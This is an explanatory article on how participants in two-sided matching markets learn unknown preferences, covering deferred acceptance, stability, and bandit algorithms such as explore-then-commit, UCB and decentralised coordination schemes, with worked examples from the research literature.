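# Learning unknown preferences in matching markets: bandit algorithms and costly information

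## What does it mean not to know your own preferences in a matching market?

A two-sided matching market pairs members of two groups, such as students with schools or workers with employers. People care whom they are matched with, and price alone does not decide the matches. Economists have studied these markets formally since the 1960s. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) describes how New York City high schools and Boston public schools came to assign pupils using a procedure from this research, and how a clearinghouse for new American doctors had adopted similar ideas in the 1950s.

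Participants in a matching market often can't rank the options on the other side, although most work on these markets assumes they can. An employer may have little idea how good a worker is until the worker has done the job for a while, and a student may need to visit a university before forming an opinion worth acting on.

Two lines of research drop the assumption that people know their own preferences. In one, people match repeatedly and learn from noisy results. Researchers model this with multi-armed bandits, a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In the other, people spend resources investigating their options before they choose, which researchers model as costly search. Researchers in both lines take their idea of a good outcome from the older theory, in which everyone knows what they want.

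### Stability and deferred acceptance

The market has N players on one side and K arms on the other. These names come from the bandit literature, where an arm is the lever of a slot machine. The players will have to learn their preferences over the arms, and the arms have their own rankings of the players. For example, the players could be employers and the arms workers. A matching gives each player at most one arm and each arm at most one player.

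A blocking pair is a player and an arm who both prefer each other to their current partners. A matching is stable if everyone finds their partner acceptable and there is no blocking pair. Gale and Shapley (2013) explained why stability matters in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper. Both members of a blocking pair gain by leaving their current partners for each other, so they are liable to disrupt the assignment.

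Here is a market with three players and three arms.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p2 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p3 | a2 | a3 | a1 |
| Arm a1 | p3 | p1 | p2 |
| Arm a2 | p2 | p3 | p1 |
| Arm a3 | p1 | p2 | p3 |

Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance procedure finds a stable matching. Each player proposes to its favourite arm among those that have not yet rejected it. Each arm holds the best acceptable proposal it has received so far and rejects the rest. Acceptance is "deferred" because no arm commits until the proposals stop.

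In round one, p1 and p2 both propose to a1, and p3 proposes to a2. Arm a1 prefers p1, so it holds p1 and rejects p2. In round two, p2 proposes to a2, which prefers p2 to p3 and drops p3. In round three, p3 proposes to a3, which has had no other offer. Every player is now held, so the process ends with p1 matched to a1, p2 to a2, and p3 to a3.

The procedure must end because no player proposes to the same arm twice. With n participants on each side, Gale and Shapley put the limit at n² − 2n + 2 rounds, which is five here. The result is also stable. If a player prefers another arm to its match, it must already have proposed to that arm and been rejected for a rival the arm prefers. Arms only switch to players they like more, so that arm also prefers its final match to the rejected player.

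If the arms propose instead, the algorithm ends after one round because each arm has a different first choice. It matches a1 with p3, a2 with p2, and a3 with p1. This matching is also stable. The other four ways of pairing everyone each contain a blocking pair. For instance, if p1 is matched with a2 and p2 with a1, then p1 and a1 would both rather have each other.

So the market has exactly two stable matchings, and it matters a good deal which one people get. Player p1 gets its first choice and p3 its second when players propose, but both get their last choice when arms propose. Arms a1 and a3 both get their first choice when arms propose, but only their second and third choices, respectively, when players propose. Player p2 is matched with a2 either way.

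### Why the proposers do best

This is a general result, at least when nobody is indifferent between two options. An arm is possible for a player if some stable matching pairs them. Gale and Shapley showed that, when players propose, no arm ever rejects a player for whom it is possible. Suppose this did happen, and that the first such rejection is arm a rejecting player p to hold player q. No arm that is possible for q has rejected q yet, and q has proposed to a, so q prefers a to every other arm that is possible for it. Since a is possible for p, some stable matching pairs them. In that matching, q has another possible arm, which it likes less than a, and a prefers q to p. Then q and a are a blocking pair, which contradicts the matching's stability.

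Players work down their lists, and no arm rejects a player it could be matched with in a stable matching, so each player finishes with the best arm it could have in any stable matching. This outcome is called the player-optimal stable matching. Of all the stable matchings, it is the best for every player at once, even though the players compete for the same arms.

A similar argument shows that the player-optimal matching gives every arm its worst stable partner. Suppose it matches arm a with player p, and some other stable matching matches a with a player it ranks below p. In that second matching, p must have an arm it ranks below a, because a is p's best stable partner. Then p and a prefer each other to their partners, so they form a blocking pair, which contradicts stability. If the arms propose instead, the result is the player-pessimal stable matching, in which every player has its worst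 stable partner.

This conflict can arise with only two participants on each side. In Roth's smallest example, each player's favourite arm ranks that player last, so a stable matching gives either the players or the arms their first choices. Gale and Shapley give a three-by-three market that also has a compromise, a third stable matching in which everyone gets their second choice.

### What a wrong list does

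Deferred acceptance takes the preference lists as given. Suppose that p3, in the market above, has its two lower choices in the wrong order. It believes it prefers a1 to a3, but it actually likes a3 slightly more.

The first two rounds go as before, and a2 drops p3. But now p3 turns to a1, which likes p3 best and drops p1. Player p1 tries a2, fails, and ends up with a3. The result is the player-pessimal matching instead of the player-optimal one. The mistake barely hurts p3, which was nearly indifferent between a1 and a3, but it leaves p1 with its last choice instead of its first. The new matching is also stable under the true preferences, so the mistake won't be corrected. Even if p3 comes to regret losing a3, a3 is now with its favourite player and has no reason to move.

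I think of this as the main difference between not knowing your preferences alone and not knowing them in a market.

 A shopper who confuses two nearly identical products can only hurt himself.

A preference list can also be wrong because its owner is lying, which is a separate problem with its own literature. *Matching Under Preference Uncertainty* (Ho, 2025) divides research on uncertain preferences accordingly, into work where people know their own preferences perfectly but the other side does not, and work where people are unsure of their own.

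Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, retell an example of the first strand in which everyone already knows their own preferences. Two schools have one seat each, and both value one student at 3 and the other at 2. Each student knows which school she prefers, but the schools consider her equally likely to prefer either one. If both schools make their single offer to the stronger student, each has an even chance of getting her, for an expected value of 1.5. A school that makes its offer to the weaker student while the other school makes an offer to the stronger one gets 2 for sure. Each school therefore does best by choosing the student the other doesn't, and if they fail to coordinate, one seat stays empty and one student has no school.

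The usual remedy is a clearinghouse that collects everyone's rankings, but people can sometimes get a better match by misreporting them. In the market above, if arm a1 claims that only p3 is acceptable, player-proposing deferred acceptance matches a1 with p3, its true first choice, instead of p1. Roth proved that no procedure that always picks a stable matching can make honesty the best policy for everyone, though deferred acceptance does so for the side that proposes. But an incentive to be honest doesn't help people who don't know their own preferences, such as player p3, which honestly reported a mistaken list.

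### Learning from noisy results

The bandit model isolates the problem of learning by experience, with one player and no rivals. In each of T rounds, the player picks one of K arms and receives a reward, which varies at random around a fixed mean that the player does not know. The player does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives medical trials as the original application, where each patient gets one treatment and the doctor never sees how the others would have worked.

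The player has to explore, meaning try arms in order to find out about them, and it also wants to exploit, meaning choose the arm that looks best so far. Every round spent on one is a round not spent on the other. The standard measure of how well it manages is cumulative regret: T times the mean reward of the best arm, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms the player actually chose. (In the research on costly search, "regret" means something else, namely having investigated the wrong things.)

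How hard it is to tell two arms apart depends mostly on the gap Δ, the difference between their mean rewards. The average of n noisy observations typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The player needs that error to be smaller than Δ, which takes around 1/Δ² samples, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed.

No method of analysis gets around this. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 1/2 + Δ, and a rule must identify it correctly 99 per cent of the time in either case. The textbook proves that, after n flips, the probability of any given verdict differs between the two coins by at most 2Δ√n. The rule needs a difference of at least 0.98, so for small gaps any rule requires more than 1/(16Δ²) flips. This lower bound is loose. A standard bound on the error of an average guarantees this accuracy with about 920 flips when Δ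 is 0.1, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01.

The number of rounds, T, matters because a player who settles on the wrong arm loses Δ in every remaining round, up to ΔT in total. Over a long horizon, the player therefore wants to keep the chance of this error to around 1/T. That chance shrinks exponentially as samples accumulate, so roughly log T/Δ² samples of each inferior arm are enough. Each of these samples loses Δ, which makes the total loss about log T/Δ per inferior arm. This loss only doubles when the number of rounds goes from a thousand to a million.

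Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm can beat this logarithmic growth if it performs tolerably on every problem. The condition is needed because an algorithm that always picks the first arm has no regret when that arm happens to be the best. For any fixed T, there are also problems where the gap is too small to detect within T rounds, and the loss on these is of order √(KT).

Three simple algorithms recur throughout the subject:

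- Explore-then-commit samples every arm a fixed number of times and then plays the apparent winner for good. It does well if the player knows Δ and can set the number accordingly. Without that knowledge, the textbook's guarantee is a loss that grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, which is far worse than log T.
- The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) scores each arm by its observed mean plus a margin, such as √(2 log T/n) after n samples, and picks the highest score. An arm can score well because it has paid well or because the player has hardly tried it. If the optimism was misplaced, more samples shrink the margin and the arm loses its appeal.
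- Elimination plays all the surviving arms in turn and drops one as soon as its upper confidence bound falls below another arm's lower bound, the observed mean minus the margin.

UCB and elimination both achieve the logarithmic loss without knowing the gap in advance.

### Learning by matching and learning by inspection

*A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2025) describes a basic model in which N players each propose to one of K arms in every round. Each arm knows how it ranks the players and accepts its favourite among those who propose to it. A player whose proposal succeeds gets a noisy reward, while a rejected player gets zero and learns nothing about that arm. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025) interprets the arms as workers, who rank jobs by salaries they can see, and the players as employers, who learn workers'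 ability only by employing them.

Rivals therefore limit what a player can learn, as well as which arms it can get. They also change the benchmark. Comparing a player's reward with what its favourite arm would give makes little sense if that arm would never accept the player. Researchers instead use stable regret, the expected cumulative shortfall relative to always being matched with one's stable partner. They have to specify whether they mean the player's best (optimal) or worst (pessimal) stable partner.

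Learning by inspection works differently. A student usually chooses a university only once, so she can't average over forty enrolments, but she can spend time or money beforehand on a visit, a trial lesson or a conversation with current students. In the simplest models, one inspection reveals an option's value exactly, so there is no noise to average away and no 1/Δ² term. She must decide which options to inspect, in what order, and when to stop. The answer depends on what she could fall back on, which the theory condenses into a reservation index for each option. It also depends on her chances of admission, because visiting a university that will reject her wastes that time or money, however good the university is.

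Bandit players and searchers also give up different things to learn their preferences. A bandit player learns by accepting some bad matches, but gets some reward even while exploring. A searcher spends resources on information before any match exists, and may sensibly choose to remain ignorant about most of the market.

Better information, even when it is free, can leave people worse off when they compete, though it could not do so for a single person choosing from a fixed menu. Ho studies applicants who learn about programmes after admission offers have gone out, as happens on visit days for graduate students. Better information changes which offers applicants accept, and so changes how many offers each programme makes and who receives one. Ho constructs an example in which every applicant gets signals at least as informative as before, but none ends up better off and some end up worse off.

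Real markets often mix the two kinds of learning. *Learn to Match* (Zong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) criticises bandit models for reducing everything to immediate noisy feedback about fixed preferences. It simulates a labour market in which firms and workers interview first, learn more during employment, and can separate if it goes badly. Interviews give only a noisy signal, while jobs also produce output. Interviews can also limit later choices. In *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (2026), participants may apply only to firms that have interviewed them, so informative interviews can still intensify competition for the same places.

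## How can a platform learn a stable matching from noisy experience?

One approach is to run deferred acceptance every round. Players tell a platform how they currently rank the arms, the platform computes a matching, and each player sees a noisy result, so the rankings should improve over time. Das and Kamenica (2005), in *Two-Sided Bandits and the Dating Market*, were the first to treat a matching market as a bandit problem. They simulated repeated deferred acceptance and compared it with two approaches that have no platform.

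### Simulated dating

The simulated market has five women and five men, who go on dates over 30,000 periods. The women do the asking, so they are the players and the men are the arms, but the men also have to learn their own preferences. Everyone ranks the other side the same way. A date with the most desirable person is worth 10 on average, a date with the least desirable is worth 6, and staying single is worth 0. The only stable matching therefore pairs the best with the best, the second-best with the second-best, and so on. Each person usually does what has looked best so far but sometimes tries something else at random, less often over time.

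Das and Kamenica tried three ways of forming matches. In the first, everyone submits a ranking and a central matchmaker runs deferred acceptance. In the second, each woman asks out one man, and each man sees all his offers before choosing one. In the third, the offers come one at a time, and a man has to answer each one without knowing whether a better one will follow. The table gives the share of 500 simulations that settled on the stable matching.

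| Exploration setting | Deferred acceptance | Simultaneous offers | Sequential offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (least) | 100% | 32% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| 0.9 (most) | 100% | 99.8% | 22% |

Noise had little to do with the failures. With simultaneous offers and an exploration setting of 0.4, quadrupling the standard deviation of the noise lowered the share of stable outcomes only from 66 to 60 per cent. The bigger problem was that a woman had to learn both how much she liked each man and how likely he was to accept her, and his answer changed as he learned about other women. In one run, the second-best man was first matched with the best woman and turned everyone else down, so the other women stopped asking him. When the best woman discovered that she could do better, the other men each moved up a place, and he ended up with the worst woman.

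A central matchmaker removes this problem because a woman no longer has to guess who will accept her. If her first choice refuses, the procedure moves to her second within the same period. But the simulated market was easy to match because tastes were identical and there was only one stable matching. We also can't tell from the simulations how much people should expect to lose while they learn.

### What the platform knows

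Liu, Mania and Jordan (2020), in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, gave the first algorithms with proven limits on that loss. Their model has N players and at least as many arms. Only the players have to learn; each arm has a fixed ranking of the players, which the platform knows. For example, the players could be employers with thousands of pictures to label on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the arms could be the workers there.

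When several players propose to the same arm, they collide, and all but one are rejected. A platform can prevent collisions by assigning each player a different arm. It receives the players' rankings but not their rewards, and players don't see each other's rewards either. The basic analysis assumes that players report their estimates honestly.

Write μᵢ(a) for player i's mean reward from arm a, and Xᵢ(t) for the reward it actually receives in round t. Let oᵢ be its partner in the player-optimal stable matching and wᵢ its partner in the player-pessimal one. The two kinds of stable regret after T rounds are:

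Optimal stable regret = T·μᵢ(oᵢ) − E[Xᵢ(1) + … + Xᵢ(T)]

Pessimal stable regret = T·μᵢ(wᵢ) − E[Xᵢ(1) + … + Xᵢ(T)]

A player's optimal and pessimal regret differ by T·(μᵢ(oᵢ) − μᵢ(wᵢ)). Kong and Li (2023) point out in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* that this difference grows in proportion to T when the player has more than one stable partner. Suppose a player's best stable partner is worth 0.9 a round and its worst 0.5. An algorithm that always matches the player with the worst one has no pessimal regret, but its optimal regret is 4,000 after 10,000 rounds.

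Either kind of regret can be negative, unlike the regret of a single learner. A player sometimes gets a better arm than it could keep in any stable matching, because a rival who would normally take that arm is exploring other arms or has misjudged it.

### Exploring first and committing later

The simpler of Liu and colleagues' two algorithms is a version of explore-then-commit. For the first hK rounds, the platform ignores preferences and rotates the players through the arms, so that no two players try the same arm in the same round and every player samples every arm h times. Each player then ranks the arms by average reward and submits the ranking to the platform. The platform runs player-proposing deferred acceptance once and repeats the resulting matching until round T.

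For this to work, the players' rankings don't have to be correct. They only have to be valid, meaning that every arm a player ranks above its optimal stable partner really is better than that partner. A valid ranking can misorder the arms above the partner or the arms below it, and can even place a better arm below the partner. In the three-player market used earlier to illustrate deferred acceptance, p1's stable partner is its favourite arm, a1, so p1 does no harm by confusing a2 with a3. But p3's ranking was invalid when it placed a1 above its stable partner, a3, and this left p1 worse off.

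The proof that valid rankings are enough takes two steps. First, the true player-optimal matching is still stable under the submitted rankings. If a player ranks an arm above its partner in that matching, validity implies that the player truly prefers the arm. Since the matching is stable under the true preferences, the arm must prefer the player it already has, so the two can't form a blocking pair. Second, deferred acceptance gives every player its best stable partner under the submitted rankings. The player therefore ranks this partner at least as high as its partner in the true player-optimal matching, and by validity this partner is at least as good.

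The outcome can be better for some players than the true player-optimal matching, which makes it unstable. If a player wrongly loses interest in an arm it would have held only briefly, the other players may avoid a chain of rejections. No player has any regret from such a mistake, because regret measures only rewards.

It remains to work out how likely an invalid ranking is. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all players, between a player's optimal stable partner and an arm that is worse for it. After h samples of each, the worse arm has the higher average with probability at most exp(−hΔ²/4). There are N players and at most K such arms for each, so the chance that anyone submits an invalid ranking is at most NK·exp(−hΔ²/4). A player's expected optimal stable regret is therefore at most

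h·(sum of its gaps) + (T − hK)·(its largest gap)·NK·exp(−hΔ²/4),

where its gaps are the differences between the mean reward of its optimal stable partner and that of each arm, negative for the arms it likes better. The first term is the cost of exploring, which rises steadily with h. The second is the cost of committing to a bad matching, which falls exponentially.

Liu and colleagues balance the two terms by setting h = (4/Δ²) log(1 + TΔ²N/4), with a minimum of one sample. The second term is then at most 4K/Δ² times the player's largest gap for any T, and the total is of order K log T/Δ².

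With two players, two arms and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives 16 × log(1,251), or about 114 samples per arm, if Δ is 0.5. Exploration then takes 228 rounds, a little over 2 per cent of the total. If Δ is 0.1, the formula gives 400 × log(51), or about 1,573 samples per arm, and exploration takes nearly a third of the rounds. Despite the extra exploration, the upper bound on the chance of an invalid ranking rises from about 0.3 per cent to 8 per cent.

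The platform has to know Δ to set h, which is hard to justify because Δ depends on the preferences that the players are trying to learn. A single learner can do without Δ by watching its own rewards and stopping exploration once the best arm is clear, but the platform in this model never sees the rewards. Rotation also wastes the time of players who already know their preferences.

### When one player's near-tie is expensive for another

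The Δ in the formula is the smallest gap in the whole market, so one player with a small gap between two arms makes everyone explore for longer. Suppose one player's gap is 0.1 and the other's is 0.5. The second player needs about 114 samples of each arm to learn its own preferences but has to take 1,573. It spends half of the exploration rounds with the arm it likes less, so it loses about 790 in total, compared with 57 if both gaps had been 0.5.

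Liu and colleagues use an example with two players and two arms to show a worse problem, which more exploration may not solve. Player p1 prefers a1, player p2 prefers a2, and both arms prefer p1. In the only stable matching, both players get their favourite. But because both arms prefer p1, p1 gets whichever arm it ranks first, and p2 gets the other.

Suppose p1's two arms differ by only 0.01 in mean reward, while p2's differ by 0.5. If p1 commits to the wrong arm, it loses 0.01 a round, or at most 100 over 10,000 rounds. Player p2 loses 0.5 a round, or up to 5,000.

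Player p2 would do no better if it knew its own preferences perfectly from the start, since it would still get the arm that p1 left. More exploration by p1 wouldn't help much either. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one, p1 will still rank the two arms in the wrong order 31 per cent of the time after exploring for all 10,000 rounds. In general, when p1's gap is below about 1/√T, p2's regret can grow in proportion to T.

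A single learner loses little by choosing the worse of two similar arms, so some single-learner guarantees hold regardless of the gap between the arms. In a matching market, another player bears the loss, so those guarantees don't carry over to explore-then-commit.

### Ranking arms by optimistic estimates

The second algorithm in Liu and colleagues needs neither a fixed exploration period nor the value of Δ. Every round, each player computes an upper confidence bound for each arm, with a margin of √(3 log t/(2n)), where t is the round and n is the number of times the player has been matched with that arm. If they have never been matched, the bound is infinite. The players rank the arms by these bounds, and the platform runs player-proposing deferred acceptance on the rankings to get the matching for that round.

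This keeps the number of rounds with an unstable matching low. If the platform chooses a matching that is unstable under the true preferences, then some player matched with arm a prefers arm b, and b prefers that player to its current partner (a blocking pair). The platform knows b's preferences and chose a matching that is stable under the submitted rankings, so the player must have ranked a above b. The player has therefore overestimated a relative to b, and is about to get another sample of a.

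From here the argument is the same as for a single learner. Each time the player makes this mistake, the margin on a shrinks, and the mistake can only happen about 5 + 6 log T/Δ² times on average before the player stops making it. (Δ is now the smallest gap between any two arms for any player, which may be smaller than the Δ in explore-then-commit.)

Adding up every possible mistake by every player bounds the expected number of unstable rounds by 6NK² + 12NK log T/Δ². The second term grows with K rather than K², even though each player has about K² pairs of arms to confuse, because players quickly correct mistakes between arms that are far apart. If neighbouring arms in a player's ranking are at least Δ apart, arms two places apart differ by at least 2Δ, arms three places apart by at least 3Δ, and so on.

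In all other rounds the matching is stable, so every player gets a partner at least as good as its worst stable one. The pessimal stable regret is therefore of order NK log T/Δ².

The constants in the bound are large. With three players and three arms, the bound is about 4,100 unstable rounds for a gap of 0.5 and almost 100,000 for a gap of 0.1. In a market that lasts 10,000 rounds, the bound for the smaller gap is therefore no guarantee, because it exceeds the total number of rounds.

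Learning is much easier in some markets. If each player's favourite arm also ranks that player first, each player's regret bound is the same as if it were learning alone. If all players rank the arms alike and all arms rank the players alike, a player's bound is larger the lower the arms rank it, but it depends on 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ². Liu and colleagues simulated this second kind of market with 20 players, and the player ranked last had negative regret, meaning it earned more reward during learning than it would have with its stable partner.

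### The mistake that optimism does not correct

So the platform soon chooses a stable matching nearly every time. But another example from Liu and colleagues shows that it may choose the wrong one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p2 | a2 | a1 | a3 |
| Player p3 | a3 | a1 | a2 |
| Arm a1 | p2 | p3 | p1 |
| Arm a2 | p1 | p2 | p3 |
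| Arm a3 | p3 | p1 | p2 |

If the players submit their true rankings, each proposes to a different arm, so deferred acceptance ends after one round and every player gets their first choice.

Now suppose that p3 wrongly ranks a1 above a3, while the other two players have their rankings right.

1. Players p1 and p3 both propose to a1, and p2 proposes to a2. Arm a1 prefers p3 and rejects p1.
2. Player p1 proposes to a2, which prefers it to p2 and rejects p2.
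3. Player p2 proposes to a1, which prefers it to p3 and rejects p3.
4. Player p3 proposes to a3, which is free.

Player p3 gets a3, its true favourite, and loses nothing. But p1 and p2 get each other's favourite arm, which is only their own second choice. Player p3 now has one more sample of a3 but no new sample of a1. Its estimate of a1 is as optimistic as before, so it ranks a1 first again in the next round, and the same matching results. If the second choices are worth 0.4 less than the first, p1 and p2 each lose 0.4 per round while this continues. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, the optimal regret of both players grew linearly.

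The earlier proof doesn't help here because the matching is stable. Arms a1 and a2 both have their favourite player, so neither would leave. The proof only covers a player who overestimates the arm it has and so gets a fresh sample of that arm every time, whereas p3 overestimates an arm it doesn't get.

This can happen even without bad luck. Suppose the market starts in the player-optimal matching with every ranking correct. Player p3 keeps getting a3, so its margin on a3 shrinks. Its margin on a1 slowly grows, because log t increases while the number of samples of a1 stays the same. Eventually a1 overtakes a3 in p3's ranking. A single learner would soon correct this by sampling a1 again, but in a matching market p3 can only propose to a1 and may be rejected. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* explains that some arms can keep a high upper confidence bound forever because the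 player never gets matched with them.

In practice p3 still gets a1 occasionally, because p1 and p2 are optimistic too and one of them sometimes ranks a3 above the arm it has been getting. But the number of these rounds grows only like log T, and it is smaller when p1 and p2 can rule out a3 quickly. If they can do so easily and p3 finds a1 and a3 hard to tell apart, p3 gets too few samples of a1 to correct its ranking.

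### How much a pessimal guarantee is worth

In the market above, each arm has a different favourite player. The platform knows this from the start, so it could match every arm with its favourite in every round. This is the player-pessimal stable matching whatever the players' preferences, as long as they find the arms acceptable. The platform would then have zero pessimal regret without anyone learning anything about those preferences. An algorithm can therefore have low pessimal regret and still do little for the players.

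In other markets, finding a stable matching does take some learning, and some sensible algorithms fail. In Thompson sampling, a popular alternative to UCB, a player draws a random value for each arm from its current beliefs and ranks the arms by these draws. *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (Kong, Yin and Li, 2022) replaces UCB with this method on a central platform where the arms propose. In the paper's three-player example, player p1 likes arm a3 best, then a2, then a1. If its draws rank a2 above a1, p1 rejects a1 in favor of a2, which sets off a chain of rejections that leads to a match with a3. If they rank a1 above a2, p1 is stuck with a1, its worst arm. Player p1 isn't matched with a2 in either case, so it never learns more about a2 and keeps making the mistake in a constant share of rounds.

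That is a linear loss even against the pessimal benchmark. UCB avoids this loss because p1's bound for the unsampled a2 would stay high while its bound for a1 fell, so p1 would soon rank them correctly. Optimism keeps a player from being stuck with a bad arm through its own ignorance, but that ignorance can still hurt other players.

The choice of benchmark matters when a market has several stable matchings. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, argue that the two kinds of regret tend to coincide in many real markets. For example, when preferences are random and one side has more members than the other, there is usually essentially only one stable matching. The two also coincide when all arms rank the players the same way. This is a good reason to take pessimal guarantees seriously, but a platform that doesn't know its users' preferences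 generally can't check whether it is in such a market.

A platform could also wait for evidence before it relies on a ranking. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (Basu, 2025) takes this approach in a harder setting, where the arms must also learn their preferences. Players and arms report a comparison only when the lower confidence bound of one option is above the upper confidence bound of the other. The platform then looks for a matching that will be stable however the remaining comparisons turn out. If it can't find one, it rotates everyone through their options for a round and tries again. The regret is logarithmic in T, and the platform doesn't have to know any gaps. But the guarantee is still for pessimal regret, because the first matching the platform can certify may not be the one players like best.

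To do well against the optimal benchmark, players need samples of arms that deferred acceptance might never give them. The rotation in explore-then-commit provides these samples, but the platform has to know Δ to decide when to stop. Kong and Li remove this requirement by letting the players decide. The players rotate until all of them can rank their leading arms with confidence, then run deferred acceptance. Their regret against the optimal benchmark is again of order K log T/Δ², and they don't need a platform.

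## Can participants learn a stable matching without a platform?

Most online marketplaces have no central matchmaker. On a site for freelance work, employers decide for themselves whom to approach and when to give up. They have to avoid collisions without anyone assigning them arms, and work out what a rejection means.

When all players know their preferences, a rejection in deferred acceptance is final, because arms only switch to players they prefer. Etesami and Srikant (2024), in *Decentralized and Uncoordinated Learning of Stable Matchings*, point out that this isn't true while players are learning, because the rival who won the arm may have proposed to it by mistake and may propose elsewhere in the next round. A rejected player who gives up on the arm may permanently miss its stable partner, but one who keeps proposing may waste many rounds on an arm it can't win.

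How well players can tell these cases apart depends on what they observe. In the most informative version of the model, everyone sees which player each arm accepted in every round, as when workers list past jobs on public profiles. In the least informative version, a player sees only whether its own proposal succeeded. Models also differ in what players know at the start, such as the number of rivals or rounds, and in whether they can follow a common timetable.

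### Staying away from arms that a rival would win

*Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, by Liu and colleagues, uses the generous version. In its algorithm, conflict-avoiding UCB, each player uses the last round's matches to list the arms it could have won: the arm it held, any arm that nobody held, and any arm that prefers this player to the partner it had. The player then proposes to the listed arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Players need to know which rivals each arm ranks above them, but they can learn this from at most KN² lost collisions.

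If every arm prefers p1 to p2, player p1 never loses a collision, so it learns as if it were alone and soon picks its favourite arm in most rounds. Player p2 can then avoid most collisions by staying away from the arm p1 picked last. When all arms rank the players alike, every player's regret grows only like log T. The regret bound is larger for lower-ranked players, because a player can lose the arm it wants whenever a higher-ranked player experiments.

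When the arms rank the players differently, this rule can trap players in a loop. Suppose p1 and p2 both prefer a1, but a1 prefers p1 and a2 prefers p2. Both players start with a1, and p2 loses. In the next round p2 moves to a2. p1 also moves to a2, because it has never tried a2 and so gives it an infinite upper confidence bound, and p1 loses. Both players then return to a1 and the loop repeats, so each gets its stable partner only every second round. Liu and colleagues also give a three-player example where the players loop even though they know their preferences perfectly.

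To break such loops, each player repeats its last proposal with a fixed probability λ instead of choosing again. If p1 stays with a1 when p2 moves to a2, both have their stable partners, and neither can win the other's arm.

With these random repeats, pessimal stable regret is of order log² T/Δ² for any preferences. The proof uses an older result that, when everyone knows their preferences, a market can reach a stable matching from any unstable one in at most N⁴ moves, each taking a single player to the best arm that would accept it. In any round, the right player moves and all the others repeat with probability at least ε = (1 − λ)λ^(N−1). The market therefore becomes stable within N⁴ rounds with probability at least ε^(N⁴), and it then stays stable until someone misranks an arm. Such mistakes happen about log T/Δ² times, and the proof allows around log T rounds to recover from each, which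 gives the second logarithm.

Because ε^(N⁴) is tiny, the bound on the number of unstable rounds is over 50 trillion with two players and two arms, even for the best choice of λ. With three of each, it is more than 10^72. The algorithm does far better than the bound in simulations of 5,000 rounds with random preferences and up to 20 players. Learning slows down as the market grows, but much less than exponentially. Still, the exponential bound may not be due entirely to the method of proof. Liu and colleagues note that similar random processes can take exponentially long in the worst case even when all preferences are known.

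Kong, Yin and Li's paper on Thompson sampling also includes a decentralised version of the algorithm, which avoids conflicts in the same way. Its regret bound is of the same order, including the exponential dependence on N, and also covers only pessimal regret.

### Taking turns until everyone has finished

Kong and Li's explore-then-Gale-Shapley algorithm avoids the exponential term by having players coordinate. The players must know T, start at the same time, and see everyone's matches in certain rounds.

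1. **Numbering.** All players propose to a1. The one it accepts becomes number 1 and moves to a2, while the rest propose to a1 again. The next to be accepted becomes number 2, and so on. After N rounds everyone has a different number, which is simply their place in a1's ranking.
2. **Exploring.** Players rotate through the arms, each starting from the arm with its own number, so they never collide. They do this in phases of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on.
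3. **Checking.** After each phase there is one round for signalling. A player that is confident of its ranking proposes to the arm with its own number, and a player that isn't proposes to nobody. If everyone sees N matches, they all stop exploring. Otherwise they begin the next phase.
4. **Proposing.** The players run deferred acceptance themselves by proposing directly to the arms, which takes at most N² rounds.

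In step 3, a player counts as confident when the confidence intervals of its top N arms don't overlap with each other or with those of the remaining arms. It doesn't need to know the order of the remaining arms because it will never propose to them. Once N different arms have received proposals, each is holding a player, so all N players have a partner and deferred acceptance stops.

The algorithm does not need to know Δ, the smallest gap between any player's top N + 1 arms. After n samples of an arm, its confidence interval extends √(6 log T/n) either side of the sample mean. If all the true means lie inside their intervals, the intervals are certain to separate once 4√(6 log T/n) is less than Δ. This takes 96 log T/Δ² samples of each arm, or 96K log T/Δ² rounds of exploration. Each phase is twice as long as the last, so players explore for at most about twice as long as they need to. The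 chance that any interval misses its true mean is at most 2NK/T, which adds at most a constant to the expected regret. Optimal stable regret is therefore of order K log T/Δ².

Not knowing Δ still means exploring for longer. With two players, two arms, gaps of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the platform that knew Δ explored for 228 rounds. In the same market, Kong and Li's players would usually explore for either 2,046 or 4,094 rounds. Everyone also still has to wait for the slowest learner, since nobody commits until all the players are confident.

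### Signalling through collisions

When players can't see each other's matches, they can send messages by colliding on purpose. *Matching in Multi-arm Bandit with Collision* (Zhang, Wang and Fang, 2022) uses such messages to get a bound on optimal regret of the same order in T, K and Δ. One player, the receiver, keeps proposing to an agreed arm. The sender proposes to the same arm to send a 1 and to a different arm to send a 0. The receiver reads a rejection as a 1.

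This works only if the arm prefers the sender to the receiver. If every arm ranks p1 first, nobody can send p1 a message. But p1 doesn't need to know whether the others have finished exploring, because they can't take an arm from p1.

Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the players into layers. Players in the top layer can all send messages to each other, directly or through other members, and nobody outside the layer can displace them. They explore until they are all confident, run deferred acceptance among themselves, and settle on the resulting matches. The remaining players and arms then form a smaller market with its own top layer.

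The paper's example has four players and four arms, and every arm ranks p1 and p2 above p3 and p4. Arm a3 prefers p2 to p1 and the other arms prefer p1 to p2, so p1 and p2 can send messages to each other. Both players like a1 best, but p1 gets it and p2 gets its second choice, a3. The remaining arms, a2 and a4, both prefer p4 to p3, so p4 forms its own layer and takes its favourite arm, a4, which leaves a2 for p3.

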